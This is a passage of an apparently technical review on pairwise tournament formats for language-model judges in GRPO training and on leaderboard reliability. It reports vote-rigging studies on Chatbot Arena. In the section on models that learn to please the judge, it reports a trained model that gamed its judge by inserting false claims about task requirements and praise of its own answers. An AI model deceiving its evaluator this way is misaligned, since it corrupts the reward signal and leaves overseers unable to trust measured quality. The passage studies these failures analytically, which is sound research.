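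In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena instead promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes after release. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) and a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow companies to test several private variants and withdraw them. If a company releases a model after anonymous testing, the model's score remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes should reduce the part of the score that is due to luck. But if the earlier votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would leave 60% of the original error.

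Arena also requires companies that show a model there before its release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. This rule addresses a problem that arose with Llama 4, when Arena said that Meta had entered a version customised "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Private testing has been common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, but we can't tell from that number how many companies chose a variant for its score.

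In training, sampling several near-identical answers also makes it more likely that one gets a high reward by luck, but GRPO updates the model on all of them. The lucky answer's high reward roughly cancels against the low rewards of the others, because they push the same features in opposite directions. The bias returns if a developer keeps only the highest-rated answer, for example as a reference answer for later prompts.

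### How few votes can change a rank

Rankings can also be fragile when nobody is trying to manipulate them. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change first place, then refitted the Bradley-Terry model without those votes to confirm the change. The table shows some of their results.

| Data | Who decided the result | Matches | Removed to change the leader | Share |
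|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | the game | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | a language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | a language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| Tennis | the game | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench | people | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The two decisive Chatbot Arena votes were losses by the second-placed model to models ranked 43rd and 45th. They mattered because the top two models were so close. Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging votes, and random removals would do much less, so the result does not mean that the whole ranking was unreliable. MT-Bench was more robust, probably because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and its human judges were experts. Rankings from human judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those from language-model judges. *A Unified Perturbation Framework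 for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) found across seven datasets that changes to less than 1% of comparisons could substantially alter a ranking.

People can change a model's rank on a voting-based leaderboard by adding votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated this and found that about 700 dishonest votes moved one model from second place to first, and about 3,100 moved another from fifth to first. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred new ones could improve a model's rank.

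The most recent of these studies, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), used about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Moving a model up two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes, and up to 10,000 could move some models as many as 20 places. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move. The number of dishonest votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so moving a model two or three places there might take up to 100,000 dishonest ones.

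All three vote-manipulation studies used copies of past data, so they show what is possible, not what anyone has done. Arena stated in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. That is weak evidence that none had occurred, because careful manipulation would look like ordinary disagreement. Arena's defences include bot detection and limits on how often people can vote, and it was adding logins at the time.

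Such defences don't help when the votes are honest but the questions are unrepresentative. Fleisig and colleagues found that adding questions in a language that suited one model could raise its rank by up to 15 places, even though each vote matched a real preference. They suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight. GRPO avoids this problem because it compares only answers to the same prompt, although extra prompts on one topic can still change what the model learns.

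Some of the manipulation relied on votes between two models other than the target. A Bradley-Terry fit estimates all strengths together, so a rival's unexpected loss to a third model can change the target's rank.

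## Tests of language models as referees

Every tournament format assumes that the better answer usually wins its match. Researchers test this for language-model judges by comparing verdicts with human preferences or known correct answers, and by checking whether a verdict stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the two answers.

### Accuracy and order effects

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, using about 541,000 verdicts. The table shows six of the judges. MT-Bench has expert human preferences, and the agreement figures leave out pairs that people called ties. JudgeBench contains harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. A flip is a verdict that changes when the two answers swap places.

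| Judge | Agrees with people, MT-Bench | Correct, JudgeBench | Flips, MT-Bench | Flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 96% | 4% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 81% | 11% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 83% | 12% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 68% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 65% | 19% | 37% |

All 21 judges agreed with people in 79% to 85% of the MT-Bench pairs, but their accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 65% to 96%. Agreement on everyday questions is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on hard ones. Norman and colleagues also report that agreement on MT-Bench, corrected for chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect. They attribute the drop to the correction, but if three verdicts were equally likely by chance, the correction would lower 85% agreement only to about 0.78. Much of the drop probably comes from the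 pairs that people called ties.

If one answer is better and a judge's verdict flips when the answers are swapped, one of the two verdicts is wrong. A judge's error rate is therefore at least half its flip rate. For GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench, flips account for roughly 5 of the 19 percentage points of error. The other 14 come from pairs where it chose the wrong answer in both orders, which swapping cannot reveal.

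Flips are more common when answers are close. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles, all of about the same relative length. When the judges had to pick a winner, the verdict flipped in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the steadiest judge, and in up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Pairs whose verdicts flipped were hardly more alike in wording than the others, so a developer could not find the doubtful pairs by measuring similarity.

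The favoured position also varies between tests. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it chose the second in 273 of the 329 pairs where its verdict depended on order. Zarei and colleagues found that judges tended to favour the summary next to the article in the prompt, so they favoured the first summary when the article came first and the second when the article came last. This held in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, but GPT-4o-mini did not switch to the first summary when the article came first. A correction for position estimated with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

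### Judging both ways or in random order

Replaying a match with the answers in the same order does not correct position bias. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs, with a reliability of 0.992, but was the most position-biased judge that Norman and colleagues tested. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured random error instead. With settings meant to make the output repeatable, one judge still changed about 3% of its verdicts between identical runs, whichever answer came first. These changes are small compared with the order effects of most judges.

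The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict flips. Judging each pair once, in random order, takes half as many judgments. Suppose a judge flips on 17% of pairs, the average on JudgeBench, and always in favour of the second answer. In a round-robin of eight, an answer that always appears second gets about 1.2 wins from its position, and one that always appears first gets none. Judging both orders gives each of them about 0.6. Random order gives the same average, but an answer's total typically varies by about half a win by chance.

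Randomizing the order of the answers turns the judge's position bias into noise without extra judging, and Zhou and colleagues chose this method for their training runs. They also enter each result in the Bradley-Terry fit a second time with the answers swapped. This makes the fit symmetric but adds no evidence, because the judge never compares the answers in the swapped order.

The second call is most useful with a weak judge. At the JudgeBench rates, it would change fewer than one of the 28 verdicts in a round-robin judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but about eleven with GPT-4o-mini. Counting those flips as ties loses almost no information. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the JudgeBench reference on 60% to 69% of stable pairs but on only 47% to 51% of flipping pairs, which is about chance. The same study predicted flips before the second call from a judge's internal activations.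 A developer with access to those activations could make the second call only where a flip is likely.

Another remedy, described in *DIAL* (2026), is to estimate the order effect as an extra term in the Bradley-Terry model, as in the taste tests mentioned earlier.

The evidence on letting the judge declare a tie is mixed. Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option and had the judge assess the summaries criterion by criterion before deciding. Together, these changes reduced order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65% for every judge and layout. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found that allowing ties made GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts depend more on order. The two studies used different tasks and generations of judges, so a developer would need to test the option with the judge and prompt used in training.

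### Measured rates of cycles

Xu and colleagues also provide the most detailed measurements of cycles. They took three models' answers to each of 805 instructions and had the judge compare all three pairs in both orders. They repeated this for four sets of models, some close in quality and some far apart. Their main measure counts all inconsistent results, including those with ties, such as when A beats B and B beats C but A ties with C. When inconsistencies with ties are not counted, nearly all that remain are true cycles.

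| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, any inconsistency | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo, any inconsistency | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Second and third close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| First and second close | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The headline rates for GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore come mainly from ties. On more than 96% of instructions, its verdict on at least one pair changed with the order of presentation, and averaging over the two orders turned many of its verdicts into ties.

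Candidate answers from one model are probably most like those in the last row. A group of eight contains 56 sets of three, so a rate of 2.9% would produce about 1.6 cycles per group. If the judge picked winners at random, a quarter of the sets would be cycles on average, or 14 per group.

Most of the inconsistency comes from order effects. In the last row, GPT-4-Turbo gave order-independent verdicts on all three pairs for 217 instructions, and only one was inconsistent. Of the other 588 instructions, 67 were inconsistent. Zarei and colleagues found the same pattern with newer judges. Among sets of three summaries where every verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped, at most 1.7% formed a cycle for any combination of judge and layout, and four of the eight combinations had no cycles. In some combinations, though, fewer than a fifth of the sets met that condition, so the low rate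 describes only the clearest cases.

Judging each pair in both orders, instead of in one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistencies by 17% to 44%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's inconsistencies rose slightly because judging both ways added ties. Those ties are harmless for training, since a verdict that depends only on position contains no information about quality.

When GPT-4-Turbo judged the closest models, having it reason before its verdict raised the number of instructions with order-independent verdicts from 217 to 301, but also doubled the rate of cycles from 2.9% to 5.8%. Rules for resolving cycles, such as Kemeny's, therefore remain relevant even when the judge reasons. Adding a checklist of criteria to the reasoning made the verdicts less consistent, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the checklist may conflict with the judge's own criteria.

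Showing the judge more than two answers at once would save calls, but how it orders two answers can then depend on which others it sees. Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama 3 judges to rank three answers, then replaced one of them. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and on where the replaced answer stood.

### Baseline opponents and Swiss-style matchmaking

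Many benchmarks save calls to the judge by comparing every model with one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models this way, using each of the 20 as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all the rankings, and on average two rankings agreed on the places of 61% of the models. When the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, there were no cycles between whole models, so smaller inconsistencies were enough to change the rankings. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, but beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o.

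A full round-robin avoids having to choose opponents, but it needs 190 matches for 20 models. Xu and colleagues' alternative, Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), needs fewer matches. It adds models to the ranking one at a time. A new model first plays a random opponent. After each match, a Bradley-Terry fit updates the estimated strengths, and the new model next plays the model closest to it in strength that it has not yet played. Each new model plays about as many matches as the base-2 logarithm of the number of models already ranked, so 20 models need 65 matches, about a third as many as a round-robin. SWIM's rankings agreed with human rankings from Chatbot Arena almost as well as the round-robin's did, and both agreed better than rankings based on a fixed opponent.

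This is weak evidence for a Swiss tournament among candidate answers. SWIM is more like a binary search than a Swiss tournament, because it has no common rounds and established models play only when matched with a newcomer. Each SWIM match also covered 805 instructions with four judge calls per instruction, so chance had little effect on the result, whereas a match between two candidate answers uses only one or two calls. With eight answers, SWIM would need 15 matches, mostly one after another, while the Swiss tournament described earlier needs 12 in three rounds.

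*SABER-Math* comes closer to the Swiss format, since it ranks 150 documents for a single query and checks the results against human annotations. But it uses 20 rounds, almost three times the base-2 logarithm of 150, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. Each document therefore has up to 20 match results, compared with three for an answer in a three-round tournament.

### Length and confident style

Some biases depend on the answers themselves, so neither swapping nor replaying removes them. Length is the best-known example. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled length, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, and winners averaged 13 or 14 words more than losers. They then had a program count the words and return each summary for revision until it met its target. The longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%, and the average gap fell to about one word.

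Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, whereas Zarei and colleagues measured about 0.25 on uncontrolled summaries. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b as judges, so the choice of judges cannot explain the gap. The difference in tasks may explain it, because a longer summary can include more facts from the article, and judges may have rewarded those facts. Norman and colleagues used only one judging prompt and warn against concluding that the bias has disappeared.

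Where length bias exists, correcting it can matter more than the choice of format. Xu and colleagues compared their rankings of 20 models with Chatbot Arena's, using Spearman's correlation:

| Format | Without length correction | With length correction |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed opponent | 81.4% | 95.0% |
| Full round-robin | 85.4% | 96.4% |

The length correction raised the correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking by 11 to 14 points, and the round-robin raised it by 1 to 4. Part of the gain from the length correction was to be expected, because the ranking had itself been adjusted for style. Still, a round-robin repeats a shared bias in every match, while a program can easily check a length limit during training.

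Confident style is harder to control because no program can measure it reliably. Tripathi and colleagues told judges to assess only whether an answer followed formatting instructions, but the judges still preferred answers rewritten to sound assertive, wordy or flattering. They showed the judges every pair in both orders, so position bias does not explain the preference.

### The case against pairwise judging

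Tripathi and colleagues found that changes of style swayed pairwise preferences far more often than they swayed separate scores. The gap was similar for all three styles tested and for all four judges, which were Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

A second experiment tested whether separate scores look robust only because they often tie. In each pair, one answer followed three formatting instructions and the other broke at least one, so the right verdict was known. Without any change of style, pairwise judging and separate scoring both usually identified the better answer. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced pairwise accuracy, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions, but barely changed accuracy with separate scores. In a third experiment, making the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive raised their Elo ratings far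 more under pairwise judging than under separate scoring.

These experiments are limited because the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first and the study left out GPT models. The format test also concerns rules that a judge can check one by one, and such checks suit separate scoring better than judging a story does.

The evidence for pairwise judging comes from answers that nobody had rewritten to impress the judge. Landesberg tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs and, counting a tie as half right, found an accuracy of 60.5% when it marked the answers separately and 80.6% when it compared them directly. On pairs whose separate marks had tied, direct comparison was 66.3% accurate when the reference scores were close and 94.1% accurate when they were far apart. Including 500 easy pairs, each with a deliberately unhelpful answer, raised the overall results.

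Wang and colleagues trained two judges from the same small model and the same human preferences, one to compare answers and one to score them. The comparing judge was clearly better at ranking, but most of its advantage in training disappeared when they converted its confidence into a score for each answer. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which pairwise verdicts matched human judgement better than scores did.

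Both findings can be true because direct comparison reveals small differences in both quality and style. Suppose a judge gives whole-number marks to two answers with qualities of 7.2 and 7.0. Both receive a 7, while a direct comparison correctly picks the first. Now suppose the second answer is rewritten in a more confident style that makes it seem like a 7.3. The marks still tie, but the comparison wrongly picks the second answer. In training, the tied marks would give both answers the same reward, while the wrong verdict would reward the confident style.

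Rounding cannot be the whole explanation, because in the format test, scoring answers separately ranked the right one first where comparing them did not. Seeing two answers side by side may also lead a judge to give more weight to differences in style.

Landesberg's test may apply best to the start of training, when the model's answers, like those in the test, have not adapted to the judge. Training reinforces whatever wins matches, so later answers may come to resemble the rewritten ones that misled the judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study.

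### Models that learn to please the judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, observed this kind of adaptation in training. They treated a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. In one experiment, they used GRPO to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, rewarding each answer by its win rate against every other answer in its group. Of the two judges used, the one that gave its verdict directly agreed with GPT-OSS-120b on 90.0% of test pairs, and the one that reasoned first agreed on 94.8%.

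When trained with the direct judge, the model learned to score well with that judge but did badly by the standard. When trained with the reasoning judge, it also improved by the standard, but it had learned to deceive both the judge and the standard. Its answers contained text aimed at the judge, including false claims about what the task required and praise for the answers themselves.

The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% scored by OpenAI's much stronger o3. Checking with an unseen judge, as Yang and colleagues also did, can therefore fail when that judge shares a weakness with the training judge. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the answers.

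Pointwise judging did not prevent deception either. In the main experiments, where judges scored answers one at a time, a similar model learned a related deception and reached 89.6% on creative writing, though only 39.1% on hard prompts. The lower score on hard prompts may suggest that pairwise training produces more effective deception, but the comparison is confounded because the pairwise judge was larger and the benchmark itself uses pairwise comparison. Pairwise training also took about six times as long.

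Several obvious defences failed in the pointwise experiments. Larger judges that did not reason only delayed the exploitation. A penalty for moving far from the original model did not prevent it either. Adding a warning about the specific deception to GPT-OSS-120b's instructions did not help it recognise the pattern.

Accuracy on a fixed test set also predicted training results poorly. A 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason agreed with the standard slightly more than a four-billion-parameter judge that did (0.88 versus 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet only training against the smaller judge produced a model that scored well by the standard, and that model did so by deception. A fixed test set contains few of the unusual answers that a model finds when it trains against a judge for hundreds of steps.

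Changing the tournament format would not remove this weakness, because every format relies on verdicts from the same referee. Rewards relative to the group can also hide it. Once all eight answers use the same trick, none gains an advantage from it, but an answer without the trick would lose its matches.

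## Training experiments that compare tournament formats

The choice of tournament format may matter less in training than in sport, because every format depends on the same fallible judge. The direct test is to train one copy of a model with each format and compare the trained models. This measures the quality of the models, and only indirectly how accurately each format ranked the answers.

### Five formats for travel planning

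The Swiss system's poor result comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 2,600 examples of travel planning with tools such as map and train searches. They then trained it with GRPO under five tournament formats, using groups of eight answers. The judge, Qwen3-Max, read each answer's reasoning and searches as well as the final plan.

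Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers to 250 test requests, 50 of each of five types, with stored answers from stronger models. A trained model's score is the percentage of comparisons it won, leaving out ties. In the table, the "Search" column covers requests to find places near a given point, and the next column averages the other four types: routes, transport comparisons, one-day trips and multi-day trips.

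| Format | Matches | Search | Other four types | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 29.7 | 13.1 | 16.4 |
| Reference answer only | 7 | 41.3 | 24.4 | 27.8 |
| Swiss | 12 | 43.0 | 24.6 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 52.4 | 24.6 | 30.2 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 69.9 | 23.2 | 32.5 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 32.9 |

Zhang and colleagues list the number of matches in the Swiss system as N log N, which would be 24, but the procedure they describe has three rounds of four matches, or 12 in total. That is two fewer than the seeded knockout and less than half as many as the round-robin. Comparing each answer only with a reference answer took seven matches and still produced 69% of the round-robin's gain over the starting model.

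The overall scores don't show that the formats differed mainly on Search requests, where the seeded knockout beat the Swiss system by 27 points. On the other four types, all five formats were within 1.5 points of each other, and the seeded knockout came last. Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeding protects good answers from unlucky early matches. But that protection should help with every type of request, so it doesn't explain an advantage on only one.

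The overall gap between the Swiss system and the seeded knockout could be due to luck in the choice of test requests. The gap is 4.2 points, and with 250 requests, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4 points. This standard error is approximate because having all the models answer the same requests reduces it, while leaving out ties increases it. The gap on Search is nearly three times its own standard error of about 10 points, so luck is unlikely to explain it.

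Luck in training is one possible explanation for the gap between the Swiss system and the seeded knockout. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, trained Qwen3-8B with the seeded knockout again, this time without the initial fine-tuning, and it scored 47.0 on Search after 120 steps. In the original study, a run that also skipped the fine-tuning peaked at 71 after 160 steps. The comparison isn't exact, because the original study's run was longer and 71 was its best result. Still, two runs with the same format differed by 24 points on Search, almost as much as the two formats did.

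### Group size and the evaluation judges

Group size made a larger difference than format. With the seeded knockout, the overall score was 20.8 for groups of two answers, 32.5 for groups of eight and 41.8 for groups of sixteen. Going from eight answers to sixteen lowered the Search score slightly, from 69.9 to 66.1, but raised the average on the other four request types, where format had made no difference, from 23.2 to 35.7.

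Judge calls may be better used on a seeded knockout of a larger group than on a round-robin of a smaller one. Training with a round-robin of eight answers, which takes 28 matches, gave an overall score of 32.9, while a seeded knockout of sixteen takes 30 matches and gave 41.8. However, the larger group requires the model to write twice as many answers, each with several rounds of tool use. It also gives GRPO twice as many answers to learn from at each step, so the gain may have little to do with the tournament.

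Some of the improvement may also reflect the particular preferences of Qwen3-Max, which was both the training judge and one of the two evaluation judges. Zhang and colleagues found that the automatic evaluation matched human verdicts only 73.9% of the time. If the disagreements were random, they would shrink a true gap between two models by about half, but a shared bias could create a gap where none exists.

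The evidence for using matches instead of pointwise scores is stronger than the evidence for any one tournament format. Pointwise GRPO stayed at 16.4, the same as the model before reinforcement learning. Comparing this result with the tournament results favours the tournaments, because the pointwise judge saw only the final answers. *ArenaFlow* reports a fairer comparison, in which a round-robin that also judged only final answers reached 32.2 with groups of sixteen.

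*ArenaFlow* also suggests that the format is not the main limit on performance. Its method keeps the seeded knockout but has the judge identify the steps that decided each match and write down reusable strategies. Training gives those steps extra weight, and later prompts include the most useful strategies. The overall score rose from 35.9 to 55.4 with only eight more judge calls per training step, and no change of format came close to that.

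### Repeated knockouts for research reports

Yang and colleagues tested a different remedy for unlucky draws, which is to run several randomly drawn knockouts rather than one seeded knockout. Each knockout starts with all eight research reports, and every round has a new draw. A report earns a point for each win, and its reward is its rescaled total across all the knockouts plus a point for following the required format.

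If the knockout is run three times, a report that wins once, loses in the final once and loses in the first round once scores 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 points. Each match takes one judge call.

They also tried a version in which the judge sees four reports at once and picks two winners. Narrowing eight reports to four and then to two takes three judge calls per repeat.

The trained model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B. The table shows scores on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 expert-level research tasks. The training judge also scored the main evaluation, which was run after 600 and 1,100 training steps. GDPO is a pointwise method that scores each criterion separately, standardises each criterion's scores within the group, and then adds them.

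| Reward | Calls per prompt | Hours to step 600 | Step 600 | Step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | none | 32.1 | n/a |
| Pointwise GRPO, one overall mark | 8 | about 11 | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Pointwise GDPO | 40 to 56 | about 11 | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
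| 4 knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| 8 knockouts | 56 | n/a | 47.0 | 53.8 |

The hours for the pointwise methods are an average over five such methods. Yang and colleagues emphasise that, at step 600, three knockouts beat the round-robin by 6.0 points with 25% fewer calls and 23.5% less time.

By step 1,100, the model trained with three knockouts had lost 4.5 points and fallen behind the round-robin model. The model trained with four knockouts, which had only matched the round-robin model at step 600, now led. At both checkpoints, the scores go up and down as the number of repeats increases, even though a steady improvement would make sense because each repeat averages out some of the luck of the draw.

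Yang and colleagues re-evaluated models from step 600 with Qwen3-30B, a judge not used in training, to check whether the models had merely learned to score well with the training judge. The tournaments in this check used groups of four.

| Reward | Training judge | Unseen judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise GRPO, one overall mark | 38.6 | 30.5 |
| Pointwise GDPO | 40.6 | 33.5 |
| Round-robin | 46.3 | 35.5 |
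| Groups of four, 1 repeat | 48.8 | 38.6 |
| Groups of four, 2 repeats | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| Groups of four, 3 repeats | 42.6 | 38.7 |
| Groups of four, 4 repeats | 49.9 | 43.1 |

The unseen judge ranked all four tournament settings above the round-robin and every pointwise method, so their lead is unlikely to come from fitting the training judge's preferences. The training judge had ranked the tournament with three repeats below the round-robin. Both judges scored four repeats well above three, which suggests that the uneven scores reflect real differences between the trained models and not just one judge's preferences.

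At step 1,100, four knockouts between pairs beat a round-robin, which is surprising in theory. Both use 28 calls, but the four knockouts repeat some pairs and on average cover at most 19 of the 28. The judge ran without random sampling, so a repeated match adds little new evidence. The result may be due to chance, or knockout points may have helped the model learn faster by giving a much larger share of the reward to the best answer.

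### How much of a gap is chance

Yang and colleagues state that their results come from single training runs unless they say otherwise. The standard deviations they report, of 0.1 or less, come from scoring the same trained models three times, so they show that the evaluation is repeatable but not how much a second training run would differ.

The ten models trained with knockouts covered five numbers of repeats, each with pairs and with groups of four. At step 600, their scores averaged 47.1, with a standard deviation of 3.9. By a rough estimate, if all ten settings were equally good, the best would lead the average by about 6 points through luck alone. The actual best led by 5.1. On average, the knockout models beat the round-robin by only 0.9 points at step 600 and 1.2 points at step 1,100.

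This estimate could overstate the role of chance, since some settings may really be better. If so, the settings that did well at step 600 should also tend to do well at step 1,100, but across the ten settings the correlation between the two checkpoints is almost exactly zero. Yang and colleagues propose that different settings suit different stages of training, with pairs working best early, when the answers vary widely in quality, and groups of four working best later. However, the averages for pairs and groups of four are within 1.4 points of each other at step 600 and within 0.4 at step 1,100.

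Longer training reduced some of the instability. After the third pass through the data, the model trained with one knockout per prompt scored 51.9, and the one trained with eight scored 55.3. With a smaller, three-billion-parameter model and groups of four, scores at step 600 also rose steadily with the number of repeats, from 42.1 for one to 45.9 for four. These results fit the expectation that extra repeats help, though the gain is only a few points.

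Other GRPO studies have repeated the same training with different random seeds, and the variation between seeds differs widely from study to study. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three runs averaged 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 across six mathematics benchmarks. *QLPO* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 points for two models, each averaged over five benchmarks. Three runs in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) had much larger standard deviations of 5, 6 and 12 points on different tests. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a range of 7.7 points across seeds when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model, more than any change to the training recipe had produced.

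Averaging over several benchmarks probably explains part of the stability in the first two studies. Those studies also used tasks with right-or-wrong answers, so results may vary more when rewards come from a judge. Most gaps between tournament formats are 1 to 6 points, which could be clear effects if the noise is at the low end of its range but meaningless if it is at the high end.

### Four ranking methods in one setup

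The best-controlled comparison is in *RankBuffer*, whose method saves judge calls by placing new answers among stored ones. *RankBuffer* trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 general prompts for 200 steps, with groups of eight answers and the same judge throughout. The score is the average over four benchmarks of writing and general instructions.

| Reward | Matches × orders | Total judge calls | Judge tokens | Average score |
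|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise GRPO | none | 31,374 | 25 million | 53.1 |
| Round-robin, converted to ranks | 28 × 1 | 103,035 | 188 million | 56.4 |
| Three random knockouts | 21 × 1 | 84,000 | 157 million | 56.8 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 × 2 | 101,388 | 155 million | 57.5 |
| Round-robin, points per win | 28 × 1 | 104,028 | 201 million | 57.7 |

The four tournament methods are within 1.3 points of each other, and all of them beat pointwise GRPO by at least 3.3 points. The highest and lowest of the four are both round-robins that use the same judge, compare the same pairs, and differ mainly in how they turn the results into rewards. The table therefore shows no effect of format beyond the effect of reward conversion and chance.

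The ranking of the methods also depends on the benchmark. Of the four, the seeded knockout did best on Arena-Hard and WildBench, the round-robin with points per win did best on AlpacaEval, and the round-robin with ranks did best on WritingBench. The two round-robins were 2.8 points apart on Arena-Hard.

Three of the methods in this setup happen to use roughly the same number of judge calls. A seeded knockout that judges every match in both orders needs 28 calls per prompt, as does a round-robin that judges every pair once. The seeded knockout finished between the two round-robins, so with this judge, judging fewer pairs in both orders worked about as well as judging every pair in one order.

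The tournaments' advantage over pointwise scoring is more convincing than the differences among the tournaments, because it also appears in the other experiments. On a set of writing benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues' seeded knockout averaged 80.3, compared with 73.6 for pointwise GRPO. In Yang and colleagues' two additional tests, one with a smaller model and one with a different training judge, all four knockout settings beat both pointwise methods at both checkpoints.

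The round-robin did not always clearly outscore pointwise methods. By step 1,100 in the main experiment by Yang and colleagues, pointwise GDPO scored 50.7 and the round-robin 50.6. GDPO scored only 48.6 in the *RankBuffer* comparison, so its higher score here may have been luck. On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, the round-robin scored 51.7 and the best pointwise method 50.6.

The *RankBuffer* comparison also has limits. The same model served as training judge and evaluator, so all the methods may have benefited from adapting to its preferences. The token count of 201 million for the round-robin with points per win is doubtful, because it matches, to the last digit, the count for another method that made more than twice as many calls. The comparison did not include a Swiss tournament.

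### Sequential rounds and training time

*RankBuffer* lists sequential rounds among the drawbacks of tournaments. The time they add depends on how many calls the judge can handle at once. Suppose each training step has eight prompts with eight responses each, the judge compares every pair of responses to the same prompt in both orders, and each call takes 30 seconds.

| Format | Calls per step | Judge handles 500 at once | Judge handles 32 at once |
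|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 448 | 30 seconds | 420 seconds |
| Swiss | 192 | 90 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Seeded knockout | 224 | 120 seconds | 240 seconds |

With enough hardware, the round-robin is the fastest of the three. With little hardware, it is the slowest, because its calls have to queue.

The times published in *ArenaFlow* look like those expected when hardware is limited. With groups of sixteen, pointwise scoring took 57 minutes, the seeded knockout 76 and the round-robin 122. These times are probably for a single training step, since the call counts are. The knockout was much faster than the round-robin even though it had five rounds instead of one. Compared with pointwise scoring, the knockout took 15 more minutes per million extra judge tokens, and the round-robin took 18. Training time therefore depended mainly on how much text the judge had to process.

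The training times reported by Yang and colleagues are harder to explain. Four knockouts and a round-robin both use 28 calls per prompt, and the procedure as written runs the knockouts one after another, for twelve rounds in total. Yet training took 73 hours with the four knockouts and 89 with the round-robin. Each additional knockout added only 3 to 5 hours, so waiting between rounds evidently did not take up most of the training time.

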